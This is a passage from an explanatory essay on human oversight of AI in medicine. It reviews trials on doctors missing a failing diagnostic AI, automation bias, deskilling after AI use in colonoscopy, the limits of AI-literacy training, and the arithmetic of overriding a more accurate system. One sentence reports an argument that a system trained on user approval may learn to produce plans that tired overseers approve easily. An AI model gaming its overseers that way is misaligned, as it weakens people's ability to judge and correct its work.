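Here h is the share of cases the human gets right and a is the share the system gets right. The formula counts the cases where exactly one of them is right, assuming they make mistakes independently. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in 100 cases.

| Overseer's own accuracy | System right 90% of the time | 60% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
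| 80% | 26 | 44 | 50 | 80 |
| 60% | 42 | 48 | 50 | 60 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a system answers yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent of the overseer's, a fall in its accuracy from 90% to 60% raises the number of disagreements with an overseer who is right 80% of the time from 26 to 44 per 100 cases. For an overseer who is right 60% of the time, the number rises from 42 to 48, which is easy to mistake for chance. An overseer who guesses will see no change. Noticing a decline this way therefore takes subject knowledge, even if the overseer can't tell who is right in any particular case. The rise is probably smaller in practice, because people and systems often find the same cases hard.

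Someone with much less medical knowledge can detect a decline by tracking outcomes. A clerk could count the patients who came back with a bleed that the tool had missed. But outcomes often arrive late, and some patients go to another hospital or never return.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice such a decline. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Every recording came with a visual display of the sound and an AI recommendation.

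The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the display and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected 58% of its recommendations there. Anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported reduced reliability.

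Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing because they make people think about a case before receiving advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who oversee agents. Answering first didn't improve overall accuracy in this trial. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation straight away.

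These participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's recommendation, did not reliably become less accurate over the four blocks. They could still do the task unaided, so tiredness and the mismatched displays are unlikely to explain most of the fall in their final accuracy. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every wrong one. Participants changed enough of their correct answers that their final accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

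The researchers reached the same conclusions after controlling for work experience and self-rated skill. That is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because only 11 participants were experienced doctors. The test also differed from practice because participants classified isolated recordings in a laboratory, without examining a patient, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would.

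### Whose accuracy has fallen?

An overseer can't easily tell from disagreements alone whether the system has got worse or they have. In the table above, disagreements rise from 26 to 44 when the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and almost as much, from 26 to 42, when the overseer's own accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

The participants who answered first seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though their accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% made participants question their own judgement. A doctor with a record of their own results on cases with known answers could have compared that figure with their own accuracy.

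To decide when to stop relying on a system, people need to estimate their own accuracy as well as the system's. In the first block, participants scored 81% and the AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. In the later blocks, their unaided answers were better than the ones they gave after seeing its advice. The decision also depends on authority, time and sometimes fear of liability, so a doctor may notice a problem and still go along with the system.

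Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the job of noticing failures, because they can follow thousands of results while each doctor sees only a few. If the share of heart sounds that an AI marks as abnormal suddenly doubles, a statistician can detect the change without knowing what a murmur sounds like. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to work out whether the system has failed or the clinic is now seeing sicker patients.

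### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

Participants in the heart-sound trial could rely on little except their own judgement, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors direct evidence that an AI system was wrong. They recruited doctors online for two experiments and, after excluding those who failed attention checks, analysed results from 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an invented drug. The AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether that patient had recovered.

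The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

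| | Label: highly sensitive | Label: less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices affected the evidence they saw. At the average treatment rates in the second experiment, a doctor would have treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and seen 16 of them recover. Among the other 30, the doctor would have treated 11 and seen 8 recover. Sixteen successes look more impressive than eight, although the recovery rate is about the same in both groups. Only about seven "highly sensitive" patients would have gone untreated, so the doctor would have had little chance to see that people recovered just as often without the drug.

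Both ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway.

Medical knowledge could not have helped the doctors spot the false labels, because the disease and the drug did not exist. They needed to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, as the statistician in the discharge-checklist example would have done. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with training in clinical research might do better, but they didn't test this. The same pattern appeared in their earlier experiments with anonymous internet users, so a medical degree seems to have helped little on this task.

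One objection is that the doctors behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result. But it explains the doctors' ratings less well than their decisions about whom to treat, because they gave the ratings after seeing all 60 outcomes.

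### Bainbridge's argument about takeover

Engineers faced the problem of taking over from a failing system long before language models existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where computers kept temperatures, flows and pressures steady. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to human operators. The operators still had two jobs, checking that the automatic system worked and taking over when it didn't.

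Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder both to notice a failure and to take over. People can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so plants need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the system can no longer do so, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

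Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators seldom use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decline without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves when they rarely use that knowledge. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

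The operator also needs to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have that feel. Similarly, a programmer who inherits half-finished code from an agent may need to work out what the agent has already changed before fixing anything.

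Some processes can fail within seconds, too fast for even a skilled person to step in. Bainbridge argues that the response to such failures has to be automatic, and that if nobody can make a reliable automatic response, engineers shouldn't build a plant whose failure would be intolerable. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine can do that itself. Human takeover matters most when a person has time to respond but the system can't easily be shut down, as with an aircraft that has to keep flying while someone finds the fault.

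The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would not have that experience. Classroom teaching was a poor substitute, since people understand and remember this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

### Do experts lose the skill?

The best-known test of this argument in medical AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

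*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

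Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the heavier workload might have lowered detection because doctors were tired or short of time.

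The AI-assisted examinations in the same period give that explanation some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 22.4% in unaided examinations during that period and 28.4% before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that trials may overstate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance has declined. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection in both groups, and the adjusted difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not statistically significant.

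Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in three months. They use this to discount other changes over time, but it also counts against a rapid loss of skill. A loss of concentration would fit better, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it.

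A Norwegian trial tested whether any harm lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
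|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Three of the six did worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started, and three did better. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any harm may fade once people work without AI for a while. Even a temporary drop would be a problem at takeover, because a doctor who has been using the system must immediately work without it.

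The trials also measured different things, since the Norwegian one didn't count polyps under 5 mm. In the review of clinical reasoning mentioned earlier, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the Polish result but dispute what it means. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same main title as the study, they call it "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel and judging what they find. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

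In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study generates hypotheses that need testing in better trials. They also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Flying by hand is the kind of physical skill that Bainbridge expected to decline with disuse. Spotting a polyp depends more on looking in the right places, so the flying result may not apply to it.

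### Skill that beginners never gain

The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice before they started using the tool. Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also didn't finish significantly faster. The engineers' general programming expertise didn't prevent those with AI help from learning less about the new library.

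Judging by screen recordings, engineers who engaged with the material tended to learn more than those who handed the work over to the AI. How they used the AI seems to have mattered, but they chose how to use it, so those who engaged may have been keener or more able.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall in supervised tests of 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it. Both experiments suggest that AI can teach people or do the work for them, and that people who mostly use it to do the work learn less.

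The Norwegian beginners' results are harder to interpret. They found more polyps while they had the AI, but once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, their unaided results were about the same before and after. The two unaided phases were about 17 months apart on average. Ordinary practice might have hidden a loss caused by AI, or beginners at this stage might not have improved much anyway. Nobody can tell which without a comparison group that trained for the same period without AI. Some of the seven beginners also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

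A hospital could detect an expert's decline by comparing their unaided results with their earlier ones. That doesn't work for a beginner who has always had AI, because they have no earlier unaided results. The hospital would need to compare beginners with people who trained without AI, and there may be fewer of those each year. An expert whose skill has lapsed may recover it with a few weeks of practice, but a beginner who never learned to search the bowel properly needs to be taught how.

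Using AI now affects who will be able to oversee it in twenty years. A hospital can rely for years on doctors who trained without AI, and its results may look excellent throughout. When those doctors retire, their replacements may have the same titles and qualifications but much less experience of doing the work without AI.

### Regular practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI do less of the thinking that good supervision requires, and so become worse at supervising. The AI could also get worse. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work when they train a system, it may learn from tired overseers to produce plans that are easy to approve.

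Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. As applied to experts, its central claim goes further than the colonoscopy evidence, in which one study found a drop in performance after the AI was removed and another found none. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions and keep track of a long plan.

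Most proposed remedies involve doing the work without AI from time to time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off" periods and to track results with and without AI separately. For trainees, Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, propose unaided sessions and formal tests of competence.

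Separate measures would help doctors decide whether to take over, because a doctor who knows their own unaided detection rate can better judge whether to trust themselves or the tool. These measures would be less help in noticing that the tool has failed. Most participants in the heart-sound trial missed the tool's decline even though they had kept their unaided skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to keep overseers alert. An overseer who misses them would take a break, change tasks or retrain. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Frequent planted errors might have the same effect, but with rare ones an employer would need a long time to find out whether someone had stopped paying attention. The employer would also have to remove every planted error before anyone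 acted on it.

Practice without AI can leave some patients worse off. With AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before they had it. If the AI caused that difference, these doctors would find polyps of that size in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did unaided for practice. The experienced doctors showed no such benefit from the AI, so their unaided practice would do patients little harm by this measure.

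Simulators avoid the risk to patients, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Training for such faults has to focus on general ways of working out an unfamiliar problem. Overseers of more reliable systems may need more of this training, because their ordinary work gives them less practice.

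## What training in prompting and AI literacy adds

Practice without AI preserves overseers' knowledge of their subject, but a hospital can also teach its doctors about AI itself. Such a course takes days rather than the years needed for specialist training. To measure what it adds, researchers would have to compare people with equal subject knowledge but different levels of skill with AI. Most of the relevant trials come from medicine, and none makes quite that comparison.

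### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

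The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases, it scored 92%. Unlike the members of the public who left symptoms out of their questions, these physicians had the complete case and could have pasted it into GPT-4.

Goh and colleagues suggested that weak prompting might explain the result. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians had no training in writing one. They proposed either training clinicians or building good prompts into the software. But as Sánchez points out, the trial didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that physicians asked good questions but dismissed the right answers.

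The trial provides only weak evidence about whether skill with AI helps. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and the rest scored about the same either way. But only nine of the physicians with GPT-4 used chatbots that often, and both results are compatible with no effect. Better prompts may also improve accuracy by less than the gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it. In a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points over a default prompt.

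### Prompts built into the software

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, built the prompting into the software. They wrote detailed standing instructions for GPT-4, so that a physician only had to paste in the case, which a facilitator demonstrated at the start of each session. In one group of 27 physicians, the system gave its diagnoses first. In the other, 43 physicians answered alone and then pasted in the case with their own answers. The system could then show both lists of diagnoses side by side, with the points of disagreement and a short critique of each.

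Physicians averaged 85% when the system answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The earlier trial used the same cases and scoring scheme, and unaided physicians did about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the redesign for the improvement.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 75% comes from the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's, so those physicians also had a second look at every case. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, and no group took a course. The participants also knew AI better than those in the earlier trial, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16%.

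One finding does show how knowledge of AI can help a user who knows no medicine. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it answered first, even though it had standing instructions to ignore the physician's answers. A user who knows this can withhold their own opinion until the model has answered.

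The physicians still needed their medical knowledge. One noticed that the system had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 8%.

### Sixty physicians who had taken a course

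*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 60 physicians who already had training in language models. The training lasted at least 10 hours and included practice in writing prompts and evaluating the output, according to the trial registration on Syfrah, a listings site. Half the physicians worked on six cases with a model and half without. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took about the same time per case.

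A rough way to compare the trials is to ask how much of the model's lead over unaided physicians the assisted ones gained:

share of lead gained = (score with AI − score without) ÷ (model's score alone − score without)

| Physicians | Without AI | With AI | Model alone | Share of lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary GPT-4, no course | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| US, redesigned system, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
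| US, redesigned system, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Pakistan, after a course | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |

The trained physicians made up most of the model's lead, which fits the idea that training works, but their trial didn't measure the effect of training. Everyone in it had taken the course, so the gap of nearly 29 points shows only how much the model helped trained physicians. Physicians with the redesigned system made up a similar share of the lead without a course. The Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score, so almost any help might have raised it a lot.

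### Planted errors after a 20-hour course

The model's advice in those trials was usually good, so a physician could do well by following it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians, also in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

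*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The altered advice was that she had ALS, which is fatal, and it cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case. Any careful reader could notice the missing test, but recognizing which disease the symptoms fit requires medical knowledge.

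Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with planted errors were right in about 62% of the altered cases, since (90.5 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 76.1. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so those who read the wrong advice may have done worse than 62%.

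The result shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians given the same advice might have scored 60%, which would mean the course added 13 points, or 73%, which would mean it added nothing.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that inaccurate information from any source would cause such a drop, so it may have nothing to do with AI. In the experiment mentioned earlier, wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, which supports the reply. To settle the point, this trial would have needed to give some physicians the same wrong advice from a colleague. The risk to the patient is the same either way, but the cause matters for training. If physicians have trouble with wrong advice in general, lessons about the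 failings of language models address only part of the problem, and practice in weighing any second opinion might do as much good.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe a trial with 111 medical students that did include such a group. They report that plausible but wrong explanations pushed students' accuracy below that of students with no AI, while correct explanations didn't improve it. Students who saw the wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right.

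### A warning for each case

In June 2026 the same team reported a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

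A general lesson that AI makes mistakes gives a doctor no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A light that turns red for a particular case does, so it could help doctors tell wrong advice from right as well as make them warier. But the three models supplied that information, so the gain is little evidence of the physicians' own skill. The researchers also tested both cues together, so the accuracy figure may have contributed nothing. Planted errors probably favour this method, because other models can easily disagree with a mistake that a researcher inserted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

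Extra information on the screen doesn't always help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system's advice was right in 75% of trials. People who saw only its overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. People who also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations, followed more of the right advice (77.4%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%). Their decisions were better overall because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. With a system that was wrong half the time, as in the nudge trial, the same change in behaviour would have barely improved their decisions.

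### Does familiarity with AI protect people?

A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After each answer, most participants received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. They also took a short quiz on AI and answered questions about their familiarity and experience with it, which the study combined into one measure of AI background. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

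These figures measure reliance, not mistakes. The advice was sometimes right, so people with the most AI background may have ignored good advice as well as bad. The top of the curve also depends on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that each extra hour of AI training makes people a little safer, since a short introduction could leave them more trusting than none.

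In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where AI is part of the training. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice may not show that AI education protects people.

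The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for AI background and practice scores, neither reliably predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being a cadet still did. Military training, motivation or the three years between the surveys might explain that difference, so the study can't show that the cadets' knowledge of AI caused it.

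AI experience may also change which errors people fall for. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations were the most misleading format for people without AI experience, who switched to the AI's wrong answer 73.3% of the time. For experienced people, it was bar charts (59.0%). Experienced people were also slightly less willing than people without experience to switch when they were wrong and the AI was right.

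AI-literate people can also misjudge how well they are doing. RealKM (2025) describes two experiments in which 240 and 452 participants used AI on reasoning problems from the US law-school admission test. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the more AI-literate participants overestimated their performance by more than the novices did.

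### Multiplier, substitute or separate skill

Some people think AI skill multiplies domain expertise, so that a course on AI helps a cardiologist more than a layperson with the same question. The professionals Grimberg and colleagues interviewed described their work similarly. The idea makes sense for prompting, because the cardiologist has more to put into the prompt. It can't be literally true of all checking, because then someone with no medical knowledge would gain nothing from the course, and even they can learn to open every reference. The physician trials can't test the idea because they included no laypeople.

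AI skill may be able to replace expertise for routine work, as others hope. In the redesigned system, standing instructions replaced the prompting skill of 70 physicians, and a clerk could paste in a written case as well as a doctor. A clerk with AI training could also run the code and compare each claim with its source. But it often takes subject knowledge to tell whether a case is routine, and the patient who blamed the vomiting on food poisoning wrongly thought theirs was.

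A third possibility is that checking under uncertainty is a separate skill. The blogger rlsutter argues in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output* that experts learn to recognise the mistakes of junior colleagues, such as an odd citation or a claim that doesn't fit the method. An AI system's mistakes often lack those signs. A false reference can have plausible authors, a real-sounding journal and a sensible date, so the expert feels as confident as when reading good human work. On this view, an overseer has to learn how the model tends to fail, how to test its claims against independent evidence and when they have checked enough. Reviewing many reports without finding out which were wrong doesn't teach this, and it makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

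The dermatology trial gives this view some support, because some physicians who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one. But rlsutter goes further and claims that experts without a habit of checking will approve more AI output than novices who have to check everything. The mammogram experiment cited in the essay doesn't show that, because wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists least and nobody made the novices check.

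The habit of checking AI output probably carries over from one subject to another, but much of the knowledge needed to check it well does not. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, though no trial has tested this. A person could learn in an afternoon to ask whether a cited test is really in the patient's record, but not to recognize that drooping eyelids and weakness that comes and goes point away from ALS.

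### The missing trial

A trial could test these views against each other by asking novices and experts, half of each group with AI training, to judge the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The table shows what each view predicts.

| View | Novices' gain from AI training | Experts' gain from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| AI skill multiplies expertise | Small | Large |
| AI skill replaces expertise in routine work | Large for routine errors, small for others | Small for routine errors |
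| Checking is a separate skill | Small, unless the course includes practice at checking | Small, unless the course includes practice at checking |

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who took AI-literacy training with a control group, outside medicine. The trained group scored higher overall on a literacy scale, with clear gains in data literacy and understanding of AI concepts. They did not score reliably higher on detecting AI or on recognising when it was trying to persuade them. A literacy scale doesn't measure whether people catch wrong answers, so a course could raise scores without improving oversight.

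Researchers can't randomly assign people to become cardiologists, but they could teach participants a small subject from scratch. The aircraft task would suit this well. Researchers could train a random half of the participants thoroughly in wing and tail shapes, and a random half of each group in how AI systems fail. The trial would have to be much larger than the physician trials, which had between 44 and 72 participants, because detecting whether AI training helps experts more than novices takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

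Such a trial would also have to measure false alarms, not only the catch rate, and teach prompting and checking to separate groups. The 20-hour course covered both skills, so its trial couldn't have shown which was worth the time, even with an untrained comparison group.

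## When the system is more accurate than its overseer

An overseer who catches errors also changes some answers that were right. If the system is usually more accurate than the overseer, the harmful changes can outnumber the corrections. Hospitals already face this possibility, since in the diagnostic trials GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals with the same AI tool for planning treatment. One follows the tool's plans automatically, while the other has doctors review and sometimes change them. If the tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%, the doctors will often have trouble telling which plans to change, and their hospital may get worse results, even though people tend to feel more comfortable when a human is involved.

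### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the system and a doctor answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and their errors are independent. The doctor is then equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

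The doctor and the system disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of those, or 69%. A doctor who always defers to the system gets 900 cases right, and one who always overrides it gets 800. A doctor who could tell who was right in every disagreement would get 980, missing only the 20 cases where both are wrong.

If d is the doctor's accuracy and s is the system's, overriding in every disagreement changes the share of correct answers by

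d(1 − s) − s(1 − d) = d − s

Overriding the system just because the doctor disagrees with it therefore improves accuracy only if the doctor is more accurate than the system. This is true even if their errors are not independent, because the cases they both get right count equally towards each one's accuracy.

Most doctors override only some of the time. If the doctor rescues a share k of the 80 cases that only the doctor gets right, and spoils a share r of the 180 that only the system gets right, then

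correct answers = 900 + 80k − 180r

A doctor who corrects the system in 60% of the 80 cases must wrongly overrule it in fewer than 27% of the 180 to improve on its accuracy. In the dermatology trial, physicians kept 64.6% of the right answers that CORA contradicted and rejected 35.7% of its useful corrections. At those rates, the doctor would correct the system in about 52 cases and wrongly overrule it in about 64.

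Evidence about a particular case can make an override worthwhile. Suppose patients' movement blurred the scans in 40 of the 80 cases that only the doctor gets right and 18 of the 180 that only the system gets right. Overriding the system in those 58 cases gains 40 correct answers and loses 18, for a total of 922. Blur is five times as common in the cases that only the doctor gets right (50% compared with 10%), and with these accuracies any sign more than 2.25 times as common in those cases would be enough to justify an override. A doctor's feeling of certainty justifies an override only if it meets the same threshold.

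Counting correct answers also treats a missed bleed and a needless scan as equally bad. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the doctor and the system are each as accurate on those patients as on the rest. In 170 cases, the doctor will diagnose a bleed and the system won't, but only 8 of those patients will have one. Ordering another scan for all 170 is still worthwhile if finding a bleed is worth more than about 20 needless scans. So a doctor who is less accurate than the system may have good reason to insist on a further test, but not on their own diagnosis.

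### Experiments in which people held the system back

In experiments, people have often reduced the accuracy of a system that was more accurate than they were. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

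The average effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, but beat people alone by 0.46 when they were. One research team used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks, two of which show this contrast. The last column shows how often at least one of the person and the AI would be right if their errors were independent.

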